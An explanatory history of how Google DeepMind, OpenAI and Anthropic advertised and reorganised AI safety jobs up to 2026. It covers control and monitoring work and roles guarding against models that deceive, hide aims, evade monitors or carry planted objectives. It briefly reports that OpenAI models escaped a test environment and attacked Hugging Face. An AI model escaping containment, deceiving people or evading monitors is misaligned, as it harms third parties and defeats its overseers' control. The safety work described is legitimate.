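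The ideal applicant had worked in machine learning engineering and had some practical experience of interpretability. The job offered much less freedom than a typical PhD and would sometimes involve tedious engineering. The interpretability team had recently cut back its research on sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating a model's internal activity into parts people can understand, because the results had been disappointing. The new group was partly a response to those results, so this vacancy reflects a change in research priorities.

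It was also a good guide to what the team did next. Shah and Farquhar's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* reports that interpretability researchers later helped put probes into Google's products to protect against misuse.

### From research to Google's products in 2026

The third announcement, *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026), used a single description, "member of technical staff", for people who would lean towards either research or engineering. METR had merged its titles in the same way four months earlier. But Google's official posting from the same month as the announcement, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), kept the old title and mentioned further openings for research scientists and software engineers. Someone counting job titles would therefore record three occupations for what the team described as one.

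Farquhar and Shah expected the team to spend a growing share of its effort putting its research into practice, which was a considerable change. In 2024 a team member had argued that focusing entirely on practical safety work would slow the team's research roughly tenfold, because most of that work had little to do with misalignment. The team had generally avoided the immediate priorities of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, because those priorities took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to the risks of future systems.

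By July 2026 the team had a new research area, Deep Alignment, which involved close work with the Gemini teams. Shah and Farquhar now thought current models were probably similar enough to the systems that would greatly speed up AI research that progress on one would carry over to the other. They also wanted to be prepared in case Gemini models drove that research in the near future. The team changed its work because its view of how AI would develop had changed. It still expected its members to think mainly about much more capable systems, and admitted that this focus had probably made it late to some useful work on current ones.

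The other practical priority was AI control, which Redwood Research also works on. Farquhar and Shah expected Google's safety to depend on control measures in the near future. Most of the team's control research so far had concerned a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They planned to work more on cases where people can no longer monitor that reasoning, and to continue working on how to oversee systems more capable than people.

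Engineering mattered more for this work, as the official posting shows. Google required a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, three years in software development or machine learning, and experience working with research teams. Hires would build control systems for Google's products and work with product teams to make sure they adopted the research correctly. In August, Google advertised the job in the US at $174,000 to $253,000 a year plus equity. Even the bottom of METR's 2026 salary range was above that range, though METR is a nonprofit and has no shares to offer.

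Misuse is less prominent in the 2026 texts and is not among the five areas where Google was prioritizing new hires: deep alignment, alignment stress testing, interpretability, agent control and amplified oversight. But the company was still working on it. Shah and Farquhar explained that Frontier Safety, once largely the team's own project, had spread to "a huge number of teams across Google". Someone who followed only this team's vacancies could therefore wrongly conclude that Google had lost interest in misuse.

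### Coding agents and shared beliefs

In its 2026 announcement, the team changed what it tested in interviews. Candidates could use coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision) in every engineering interview. Farquhar and Shah expected that most candidates who chose not to use agents would fail. They cared mostly about how productive a person would be with strong agents, and did not set the short programming puzzles that many technology companies use.

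Researchers still had to be fairly skilled engineers. But an interview that allows unlimited help from an agent presumably tests whether candidates can decide what to build, give clear instructions and notice when the result is wrong, more than whether they can write the code themselves. The new announcement omits the 2022 test of reproducing a paper in a few hundred hours, which would be hard to interpret now that an agent can do much of the programming. The announcements do not show whether agents reduced the number of engineers the team needed, but the team was still hiring in all its research areas.

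The team also began asking applicants for more agreement about AI risk. In 2022 and 2025 it wanted people who understood the basic motivation for alignment and could reason about systems that didn't exist yet. In 2026 it wanted people who accepted that AGI might come soon and might threaten humanity's existence, and that they had a responsibility to do something about it. Team members could disagree about the details and the best plan, and they did.

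Google's official posting gives the team's aim as reducing "existential and catastrophic risk" but lists no such belief among the qualifications. Anyone who read only that posting would not have known how much their reasons for applying mattered. Farquhar and Shah asked applicants to explain those reasons in a paragraph, especially if their previous jobs did not show an interest in extreme risks.

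The team's expectations changed after 2022, but less than they appear to have. The old Alignment Team already expected every project to address existential risk, while Scalable Alignment, which worked on oversight, welcomed people with other motives. By 2026 the whole safety team expected its recruits to take existential risk seriously, including those who worked on oversight.

### Governance, ethics and safety review in other teams

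Google DeepMind also hired for governance and ethics, but mostly outside this team. In an undated notice, its Long-term Strategy and Governance Team sought people to study the risks and opportunities of advanced AI and recommend better ways to govern it. The team asked for a PhD or equivalent experience in a relevant field, and drew on political science, international relations, economics, history, ethics and philosophy as well as technical AI. Technical knowledge of AI was preferred but not required. A leader of DeepMind's technical safety work said the two groups were building close links to design governance and alignment mechanisms together.

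The governance group's name changed at least twice. Google DeepMind was recruiting for a Frontier Safety and Governance Team in 2024 and later for Frontier Strategy and Governance. In the later posting, it asked for expertise in subjects including forecasting, international security and risk management, and no longer listed ethics and philosophy. Both lists were only examples of useful backgrounds, so the omission is weak evidence that the team had stopped wanting philosophers. The additions are more informative because they suggest the team was preparing for particular risks and for competition between states.

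Google DeepMind had a separate ethics team, called HEART, in its responsibility research division. The team advertised for a *Research Scientist, Humanity, Ethics and Alignment*, with a deadline in November 2024. HEART studied AI agents, advanced assistants and "value alignment", the question of which human values an AI system should follow. The team wanted candidates with a PhD in philosophy, social science, computer science or a related field, and influential publications on AI, ethics and society. Experience of including the perspectives of different communities was an advantage. The researcher would work with the safety teams but would not join them.

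Google DeepMind's *AGI Safety Manager* job, which a job site removed in November 2024, also combined extreme risks with social effects. The manager would work in the Responsible Development and Innovation team and support the AGI Safety Council, which Google DeepMind (2025) described as led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company. The council dealt with extreme risks from misalignment, misuse or "structural risks", which arise from the way AI changes society rather than from one faulty system or malicious user. The manager would review research projects for safety and assess their wider effects on society. Applicants had to be familiar with AGI safety and able to manage complicated processes and explain technical ideas simply. The job was administrative, but it covered more of the concerns in this history than any of the research posts did.

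Google DeepMind also advertised human and social research roles elsewhere in the company. Its *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research* role covered the political, economic, social and cultural effects of AGI. For another role, it sought a psychologist or sociologist with a PhD and experience in subjects such as child development and attachment theory. For *Research Scientist, Multimodal Alignment, Safety, and Fairness*, a post in its Frontier AI unit, it sought experience in modelling how AI and society affect each other. At least one part of Google DeepMind therefore still advertised alignment and fairness as a single job.

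### Did ethics leave the safety team?

The wording of the announcements is the best evidence that ethics stopped being part of the team's work. In 2022 Scalable Alignment wanted to remove subtle biases, listed the 2021 paper on ethical and social risks as an example of its collaborative work, and invited applications from people who cared about such harms. The 2025 and 2026 announcements contain no similar invitation and no longer include posts for cognitive scientists. The stated goal also narrowed from doing what people want to addressing severe harms, and then to addressing existential risk.

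Older evidence suggests that ethics was never fully part of the team. DeepMind created a separate research unit for ethics in October 2017. Legassick and Harding (2017) justified it in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* by arguing that technologists must take responsibility for the social effects of their work. That December, DeepMind (2017) mentioned both the new unit and an "established technical safety team". The 2022 posting for Scalable Alignment named Ethics and Society as one of the other teams it worked with. The posting's invitation to people worried about social harms was limited to those interested in harms that are difficult for people to detect. Subtle bias was both a social problem and a good test of whether people could supervise an AI system whose mistakes they could not see.

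The second account fits the organisation better. Ethics as a profession, with its own methods and qualifications, had its own unit more than four years before the first of these announcements. The safety team seems to have lost only a stated interest in present social harms and a job for people who study human judgement.

Even that loss may partly reflect work moving to another team. In 2025 applicants had to choose between Shah's team and a sister team called Gemini Safety, which dealt with the current models. Shah described his team as more research-driven and Gemini Safety as more focused on execution. In 2024 the wider safety organisation had also included a group working on how to align AI with people who hold different values. Someone worried about biased answers might have applied to Scalable Alignment in 2022, but in 2025 Gemini Safety would have been a more obvious choice.

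The company grew a great deal between the announcements. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Brain, its other leading AI research group. A year later it moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind, according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. A larger company with a widely used product can support several specialised safety teams, so one team's goal may narrow while the company's range of concerns stays the same or widens.

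Authorship also matters, because Irving co-wrote only the 2022 announcement, and the jobs for cognitive scientists fitted his research especially well. The 2026 team did not advertise for cognitive scientists but was still studying human judgement. Shah and Farquhar described a study in which people checked AI-written answers for factual errors. Evidence gathered by an AI helped them a lot, but details of the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much.

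The readership changed less. The 2022 announcement appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already worried about existential risk, and the 2026 one appeared in the team's own newsletter. A friendlier audience therefore probably does not explain why the team became more explicit about existential risk. Farquhar and Shah said they described their outlook in such detail to attract people who would like working that way.

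Google DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, stepped down as CEO in early August 2026, soon after the July announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Later that month, Google prepared to move about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. This may have affected HEART, which was on the responsibility side of the company in 2024.

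DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) used "AI safety" in its headline for what the article called a responsibility team. The label was reasonable because, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relied on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, the team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots. Google's use of "responsibility" therefore covered catastrophic risks as well as everyday harms. DIGITIMES reported fears inside the company that the move would make the team less independent and less able to identify dangers in new models.

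## OpenAI: safety team names and what happened to the teams

OpenAI has created and closed safety teams more often than Google DeepMind. Job postings and news reports record most of these changes, but many of the postings survive only as copies on other job sites. For example, the page where OpenAI once advertised for a Superalignment engineer now shows its general list of vacancies. The copies are often undated, and a dated copy shows only that OpenAI had written the text by that date.

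| Team | Period | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied AI (safety engineers) | About early 2023 | Stop abuse of released products | OpenAI later advertised the same work in Safety Systems |
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Keep control of AI much smarter than people | Closed; an Alignment team was hiring by December 2024 |
| Preparedness | From October 2023 | Track and reduce catastrophic risks | Reportedly closed in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |
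| Safety Systems | From late 2023 | Release models safely | Grew into a department with many teams |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Prepare OpenAI and the world for AGI | Closed; part of its work went to the chief economist |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Promote the company's mission | Closed; its seven staff moved to other teams |
| Agent Safety | By September 2026 | Prevent harmful actions by AI agents | Seems to have taken over work from the Alignment department |

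### Safety jobs before Superalignment

OpenAI had a dedicated technical safety team by 2018, when Nate Soares of MIRI mentioned it to applicants. In February 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, and the company announced plans to hire social scientists full-time. Language models could not yet argue well enough to test how reliably people judge a debate, so the paper proposed experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Irving later pursued this interest at DeepMind.

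Other safety staff at OpenAI worked on its products. The *Software Engineer, Safety* job was in Applied AI, the team that released the company's technology to the public and promised to "ensure that these powerful tools are used responsibly". The team listed GPT-3, Codex and DALL-E among its releases but not ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, so OpenAI probably wrote the posting before then or soon afterwards. It offered $200,000 to $370,000 for building systems to detect abuse and moderate content, which internet companies call "trust and safety" work.

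The company also had an alignment team. An undated posting, OpenAI's *AI Alignment*, describes the team's technical work to ensure that AGI "aligns with human values and follows human intent". Its main approach was to engineer a "scalable training signal". The same phrase appears in the alignment plan OpenAI published in August 2022, so the posting is probably about as old as the Applied AI one. OpenAI was therefore already hiring for separate teams to work on product protection and research on future systems.

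### Three new teams in 2023

Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023. By December the company had given up looking for a successor and was replacing the division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a news item based on reporting by The Information. Safety Systems would work on releasing models safely, Preparedness would assess the risks of new models, and Superalignment would work on aligning AI smarter than people. "Replacing" is a little misleading, because Superalignment had existed since July and had more in common with the old alignment team than with content moderation.

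OpenAI wrote in *Research Engineer, Superalignment* that the team would ensure that superintelligence, "an AI system vastly smarter than humans", follows human intent. OpenAI had changed the target from AGI to superintelligence but kept a sentence from the undated alignment posting, which said the team would "explore the scalability of alignment techniques and identify potential breaking points".

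*OpenAI is hiring for new Superalignment team* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2023) recorded the terms that December. Research engineers and scientists would earn $245,000 to $450,000. OpenAI wanted to solve the superalignment problem within four years and said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Job advertisements rarely include a deadline or a commitment of computing power, and these details made OpenAI's later change of plan easy to see.

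### Three closures

Superalignment lasted about ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’* reported Leike's public complaint that the company's "safety culture and processes" had come second to its products. OpenAI told Bloomberg News that it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and his numbers are estimates, but if they are roughly right, much of the expertise left OpenAI instead of moving to another team.

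By December 2024, OpenAI was hiring for an Alignment team. In the posting *Research Engineer, Alignment*, the company said it wanted systems that were "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", and that the team would focus on "risks that we can quantify". This wording seems to favour problems that researchers can measure in existing models, since the risks of a superintelligence that nobody has built are hard to quantify. The team still wanted its methods to work as AI systems became more capable.

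Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. The team closed when he left in October 2024. Part of its work went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage did not say where the other staff would go, according to Fortune (2024). After that, anyone following only OpenAI's safety postings would have lost track of this work, even if it continued.

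The Mission Alignment team had a misleading name. The team, which OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced in September 2024, was meant to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". According to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*, an OpenAI spokesperson described the team as a support unit that had explained the mission to employees and the public, and said the whole company now did this.

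The name "Mission Alignment" confused at least one journalist. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a news report from February 2026, describes Achiam as the former head of OpenAI's "Alignment team" and quotes that team's job posting. But OpenAI was still recruiting alignment researchers that May, when it published *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026). Of the three teams that closed, only Superalignment did technical research on alignment.

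### Did product protection replace research on future systems?

Two OpenAI postings in Safety Systems, *Software Engineer, AI Safety* and *Researcher, Safety Oversight*, complicate the view that OpenAI gave up research on future systems in these years and put its safety staff to work protecting its products. The closure of Superalignment, which came before both postings, supports that view.

| | Software Engineer, Safety | Software Engineer, AI Safety | Research Engineer, Superalignment | Researcher, Safety Oversight |
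|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Applied AI | Safety Systems | Superalignment | Safety Systems |
| Date | About early 2023 | By April 2025 | By December 2023 | By March 2025 |
| Team's goal | Bring OpenAI's technology to the world safely | Safe deployment of the most advanced models "and future AGI" | Make superintelligence follow human intent | Keep oversight of the most advanced models as they improve |
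| Main duties | Build systems against abuse and harmful content | The same | Test how far alignment methods scale | Build AI monitors that detect misuse and misalignment; test safeguards; choose research directions |
| Salary | $200,000–$370,000 | $207,000–$385,000 | $245,000–$450,000 | $245,000–$440,000, later $380,000–$500,000 |

The two software jobs are nearly identical. By April 2025, OpenAI had changed the title, the team and the description of the team's purpose, but the engineer would still build and maintain systems for moderating content and preventing abuse. OpenAI now described this work as AI safety, and was looking for people who had worked on fraud, abuse or content safety, or who were excited about "present-day ('now-term') AI safety".

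Safety Oversight is stronger evidence against the simple account, because its duties cover both misuse and misalignment, in released products and future AGI. The researcher would train AI models to monitor other models and improve models' ability to reason about human values. OpenAI wanted at least four years' experience in AI safety, in areas such as human–AI collaboration, fairness and bias, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers). Irving and Askell's concern with human judgement is still a research topic here, but OpenAI asked for degrees in computer science, machine learning or a related field.

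This team had also changed its name. A copy of OpenAI's "Safety Oversight" posting still has "safety-reasoning" in its web address. OpenAI was using the new name by 28 March 2025, the date on its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Safety Oversight* (2025). Since then the bottom of the salary range has risen by 55% and the top by only 14%, perhaps because OpenAI now wants more senior people.

Other teams in Safety Systems divided the work more finely. OpenAI's *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training* described the goal as "precisely implementing robust, safe behavior in AI models", including when malicious users try to get around it. The researcher would put new training methods into OpenAI's main models. Pretraining Safety worked at an earlier stage, when a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* (October 2025) said the team's researchers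 would study "how and when unsafe behaviors and goals emerge". By then, OpenAI was hiring a safety researcher to look for models that develop goals of their own, a classic concern of alignment research.

Safety Systems also included subjects that Google DeepMind mostly kept outside its main safety team. OpenAI's *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* covered the social effects of AI, ways for the public to influence models' values, and people's tendency to treat AI as human. *Researcher, Safety & Privacy* combined detecting harmful use with protecting users' data. In *Model Policy*, the team's task was to align models' behaviour with "desired human values and norms". Ethics and safety were therefore in the same department, though they still had separate job descriptions.

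These postings can make the department look more unified than it was. Several use almost the same paragraph about building and deploying safe AGI, even where the job is ordinary software development. The posting for *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* includes that paragraph, but the job was to build internal tools for staff working on problems such as users' mental health. It required five years of engineering experience and skill in web programming, but no direct experience of AI, and the salary was $185,000 to $385,000. Some product protection work was outside the department. For example, *Software Engineer, API Safety* was in the product group that serves outside developers.

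The postings show that OpenAI's research on future systems moved closer to products. Superalignment was for systems that didn't exist yet. Researchers hired through the posting *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* would study long-term questions about supervising AI while building monitors for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and their projects would usually last three to six months. The postings don't show how many people or how much computing power each kind of work received, so OpenAI could have cut research on future systems sharply while continuing to advertise for it.

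By September 2026 OpenAI was advertising much the same work in a different department, Safety Systems. The posting for *Researcher, Agent Safety, Oversight and System Mitigations* mentioned the same monitoring of Codex and repeated, with small changes, a sentence about how to supervise, constrain and correct increasingly capable systems. The required skills had changed more than the topic. OpenAI now wanted people who understood computer security, such as how to isolate a program so that it can't reach private data, instead of people with experience in training large models. A related job in training and evaluation required no experience in safety or alignment, and OpenAI welcomed applicants who had only recently decided that the subject was important.

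### The Head of Preparedness

Preparedness was the team most clearly concerned with catastrophe. OpenAI's *Researcher, Loss of Control* (2026), posted in March, describes the team's task as "identifying, tracking, and preparing for catastrophic risks related to frontier AI models". The team also maintained the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

The team's leadership changed often. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over in July 2024 and had given up the role by April 2025 to become an intern elsewhere in the company, according to the newsletter *Obsolete*. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head at $555,000 a year plus equity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) described the job as leading the technical strategy behind the framework and putting it into practice. OpenAI's *Head of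 Preparedness* placed the job in Safety Systems.

Altman promoted the vacancy himself and mentioned cybersecurity and users' mental health among the harms the new head would deal with (Rogelberg, 2025). Mental health was an odd fit for a team that dealt with catastrophic risks. Altman may have been thinking of public criticism of ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users, so his post may not reliably describe the team's research. OpenAI filled the job in February 2026, but by August the new head had moved to work on AI self-improvement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

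### A researcher for AI that improves itself

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. OpenAI's advertisement for a safety researcher working on recursive self-improvement was originally titled *Researcher, Loss of Control*. In the March 2026 version, the researcher would build protections against models that deceive people, pursue hidden aims or evade monitoring, in OpenAI's products and in its internal use of AI. Applicants needed experience training and fine-tuning language models and designing safeguards. The salary was $295,000 to $445,000.

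OpenAI then rewrote the text of *Researcher, Loss of Control* under the same title. In the undated new version, the job's purpose was to prepare for recursive self-improvement, and the new hire would work on problems that "might exist in the future, but might not exist now". One task was to estimate how quickly AI was taking over the work of OpenAI's technical staff, using tests of coding ability, staff surveys and the company's spending on its own coding agents. Others were to stop outsiders from planting hidden objectives in a model through its training data, and to develop ways to check whether companies or countries were keeping to a future AI safety agreement. The job combined alignment, information security and governance.

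The list of required skills became shorter and vaguer. OpenAI no longer named programming tools or training methods. It wanted an "exceptional technical executor" with good strategic judgement who could turn a broad aim, such as preparing for future threats, into a specific project. Experience in machine learning research or alignment was only a bonus.

The title changed last. A copy of the renamed posting with the original salary still has "loss-control" in its web address. By October 2026, the posting for *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* offered $380,000 to $500,000 and listed London as a location. It put more weight on monitoring, including what to do if people can no longer follow a model's written reasoning. OpenAI was still advertising the role that month and had not said whether it had hired anyone.

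Another OpenAI team was hiring people to bring about self-improvement. People hired for the job *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* would build AI systems that "accelerate and ultimately conduct high-quality research" and measure the effect on the safety of OpenAI's internal systems, so the team had some safety duties of its own. The salary range was $295,000 to $445,000, below the October range for the safety researcher, though the postings may date from different months. The safety job is direct evidence against the claim that OpenAI stopped hiring people to work on future risks, but the company expected those risks partly because of its own research.

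### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. In a staff memo quoted by WIRED, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence" and that the demands on safety were increasing. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Achiam, the former leader of Mission Alignment, had also left by mid-August.

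That month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. The report was especially damaging because OpenAI's models had recently escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the changes would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together, according to CTech.

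OpenAI's job postings give some support to its denial. A copy of *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* from August 2026 still described Preparedness as a working team responsible for misuse, misalignment and security. OpenAI was looking for people enthusiastic about "long-term AI safety". A posting can easily stay online after the team it describes is gone, but OpenAI had revised the self-improvement posting by October and still said that Preparedness was hiring.

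The same revision also suggests that the team had changed. In the earlier version, Preparedness was responsible for keeping "misuse safeguards, alignment tools, and security measures on track". The October version reads "misalignment safeguards, alignment tools, and on track", which is ungrammatical, apparently because someone replaced "misuse" with "misalignment" and deleted "security measures" without repairing the sentence. This fits the arrangement OpenAI described, with separate leaders for separate subjects, although the editor may only have been adapting the paragraph to one job.

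Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about the word "disbanded". The name was still in use and people were still applying to join the team, but OpenAI's reply mentioned three subject leaders and no head of Preparedness. The company had offered $555,000 for one person to oversee all these risks, and eight months later it was defending a structure that divided those responsibilities among several people.

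### The Safety Transparency Editor

By mid-July 2026 OpenAI was also recruiting a *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems* to lead the writing of system cards, the documents in which the company explains how it tested a new model and what protections it added. The editor would also write about safety policies and help develop the Deployment Safety Hub, a public website about this work. OpenAI wanted an exceptional writer who could learn technical subjects quickly and would use AI to automate much of the drafting and checking. It offered $220,000 to $245,000 and did not require a technical degree.

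OpenAI listed the job under Marketing, but the editor would work with the Trustworthy AI team in Safety Systems. The editor would find the "narrative thread" in complicated evidence and work with product marketing, but would also decide which caveats to emphasize and explain what remained uncertain. Governments, journalists and outside researchers rely on system cards to judge whether a model is safe, so the editor's choices could affect how much they learn about a model's failures. In the companies' early safety postings, writing for the public was usually a small part of a researcher's job. OpenAI now had enough of this work to hire someone mainly to explain other people's safety research.

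## Anthropic and the hiring of weapons, fraud and cyber specialists

The Google DeepMind and OpenAI postings survive as individual documents. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models, and a copy of its full list of vacancies on 7 March 2026 also survives. *Join our team* listed several hundred openings, most of them in sales, engineering, finance and other business functions. Readers can use it to compare the company's safety teams with each other and over time.

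### Safety openings on one day

The list gives only titles and locations, so any sorting depends on how Anthropic worded and ordered the titles. Each job is counted here under the team named in its title. Fourteen neighbouring titles, from "Biological Safety Research Scientist" to "Threat Collections Engineer", evidently belong to the Safeguards department, so they are counted there even where the title lacks the word "Safeguards".

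| Group | Openings | Of which expressions of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 7 | 3 |
| Dangerous-capability testing (Frontier Red Team) | 4 | 0 |
| Safeguards | 22 | 0 |
| Societal impacts | 2 | 0 |
| Public policy | 8 | 0 |

Safeguards, the team responsible for stopping misuse of Anthropic's products, had about half of the 43 openings. The Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do, was hiring people to work on cyberattacks, autonomy, hardware and "emerging risks". Half of the policy jobs involved working with state and local governments in different parts of the United States.

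The counts depend heavily on how the jobs are classified. Counting only titles that contain "Safeguards" cuts the 22 openings to 12 and excludes the specialists in chemical weapons, biology and cybercrime. Sorting by the word "policy" would move five jobs out of Safeguards and put the chemical weapons expert in the same category as the lobbyists. Alignment and interpretability had four vacancies without the expressions of interest, and nine entries with Anthropic's two fellowships, in AI safety and AI security. Safeguards had more openings than alignment and interpretability under all of these rules, but the margin could be as wide as 22 to 4 or as narrow as 12 to 9. The work also overlaps, since Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists safeguards research among the alignment team's topics.

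The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours listed 38 open roles at the company on 27 March (80,000 Hours, *Anthropic*). That is close to the 43, but it includes information security roles, which the 43 leave out, so 80,000 Hours was probably stricter about which other roles it counted.

A list of openings from one day doesn't show how many people were already doing the work, and it goes out of date quickly. Jobera's *Anthropic*, a page on a job-search site, counted 393 openings in May 2026, with 95 new and 147 closed that month. Four alignment vacancies could mean that Anthropic gave the subject a low priority, had nearly filled the team, or found people in other ways. The third explanation is at least partly right. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have passed through its fellowships since early 2025, yet the fellowships took up only two lines of the March list.

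In December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed seven teams, including alignment, interpretability, the Frontier Red Team and societal impacts. It did not list Safeguards, though that team had been recruiting for more jobs in March than those four combined.

### How trust and safety became Safeguards

In 2021 Anthropic had no public product, so it had no users to police. That July, *Many open roles at Anthropic, please join us!* (Olsson, 2021) listed openings in research engineering, machine learning systems, infrastructure, societal impacts and a residency programme. In November, *[Job] AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic* (Jones, 2021) sought people who could write pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) for major machine learning libraries, "as this is what all our research reduces to". A longer recruiting essay, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021),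 asked readers to put the same test to any great engineers they knew.

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and was soon hiring for trust and safety, a function it borrowed from social media companies. *Trust and Safety Threat Investigator* (2023), published by May of that year, described a job in which one investigator would cover every kind of misuse. The company wanted experience with automated detection, content moderation or policy, and mentioned no particular weapon or crime. By March 2026 it was advertising for three technical investigators, one each for cyber threats, large-scale abuse, and CBRN-E (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, plus explosives).

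Anthropic changed the name of one engineering job while the work stayed much the same. In about 2023, it advertised for a *Software Engineer, Trust & Safety* to monitor models, detect abuse and report patterns of misuse to researchers, who would train the models to resist them. The later posting, *Software Engineer, Safeguards*, lists nearly the same duties and still calls the applicant "a trust and safety software engineer". By January 2026 Anthropic had changed that phrase to "a software engineer on the Safeguards team", but it labelled the department "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)".

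The experience Anthropic wanted did change, rising from two or three years to between three and ten or more. The company also changed how it described itself. The 2023 version refers to "committed business leaders working closely with engineers to commercialize" its models, while the same sentence in the later version includes researchers and policy experts. Standard company descriptions are weak evidence, but this change suggests that Anthropic first treated the job as part of selling a product and later as part of its safety mission.

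Anthropic was using the new name, Safeguards, by 5 April 2025, the date of a copy of its *Safeguards Policy Analyst* posting. The older kind of work continued under that name. In June 2025, the first task listed in its *Safeguards Analyst, User Well-being* posting was to expand the enforcement of child safety rules, a task familiar to staff at any large social network.

Safeguards took on a much less familiar task in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3. These come from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's protections to how dangerous its abilities might be. According to a recruiting post from that year, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, Safeguards now had to protect the world in case Claude could give real help with dangerous activities. The team built classifiers, which check a conversation's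 text for signs of trouble, and probes like Google DeepMind's. Both ran on every Opus conversation, and the team wanted machine learning experts to improve them. The team had its roots in content moderation and was now responsible for preventing catastrophes, but it still described its subject as "present day and near future harms", which leaves more distant harms to alignment researchers.

OpenAI relabelled its abuse-detection jobs as AI safety around the same time. Much of the apparent growth in safety hiring at both companies came from counting an existing profession as AI safety.

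### An expert in chemical weapons

Anthropic's job posting for a *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* describes a specialist who would decide what classifiers built by machine learning experts should look for. The manager would work out how an attacker might make a weapon, including which ingredients and synthesis methods to watch for, and then design tests of how much a model knows about them. They would also review users' conversations for violations, respond quickly to dangerous requests and turn their knowledge into requirements for the software engineers who build the detection systems.

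Anthropic wanted a PhD in chemistry, chemical engineering or a related field and at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives. It also wanted knowledge of "dirty bombs", which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Experience at an international weapons inspectorate, a national laboratory or a defence contractor would help. The qualifications did not include programming or machine learning, apart from familiarity with the software chemists use. The salary was $245,000 to $285,000.

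News organisations noticed the job in mid-March. Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026) reported that Anthropic had posted it on LinkedIn about a week earlier, but Anthropic had been advertising it since at least 13 January. The timing of the news coverage is therefore a poor guide to when the company became worried about chemical weapons. Anthropic listed the job again on 28 April, perhaps because few people have these qualifications and it had struggled to find anyone, or because it wanted more than one person. According to a BBC article republished by MyJoyOnline, Anthropic said it had already created similar jobs in other sensitive areas.

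OpenAI was recruiting in the same field at higher pay. The BBC found a vacancy for a researcher in biological and chemical risks at up to $455,000. The newsletter Upstarts Media found one at $460,000 or more for a "Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk", who would make the main technical decisions on biological risk. In July OpenAI was offering a researcher $295,000 to $445,000. These were research jobs, so the higher pay does not by itself show that OpenAI valued the subject more. Anthropic's closer equivalent would be the biological safety research scientist on its March list.

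### The July openings and the work of an enforcement analyst

According to Axios' *Help wanted*, Anthropic had 32 openings in July 2026 for people to stop AI from being used for harms ranging from homemade explosives to nuclear weapons. The analysts among them would specialise in areas such as chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime, with salaries in the middle to upper $200,000s. Axios did not explain how it chose the 32, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 22 Safeguards jobs in March.

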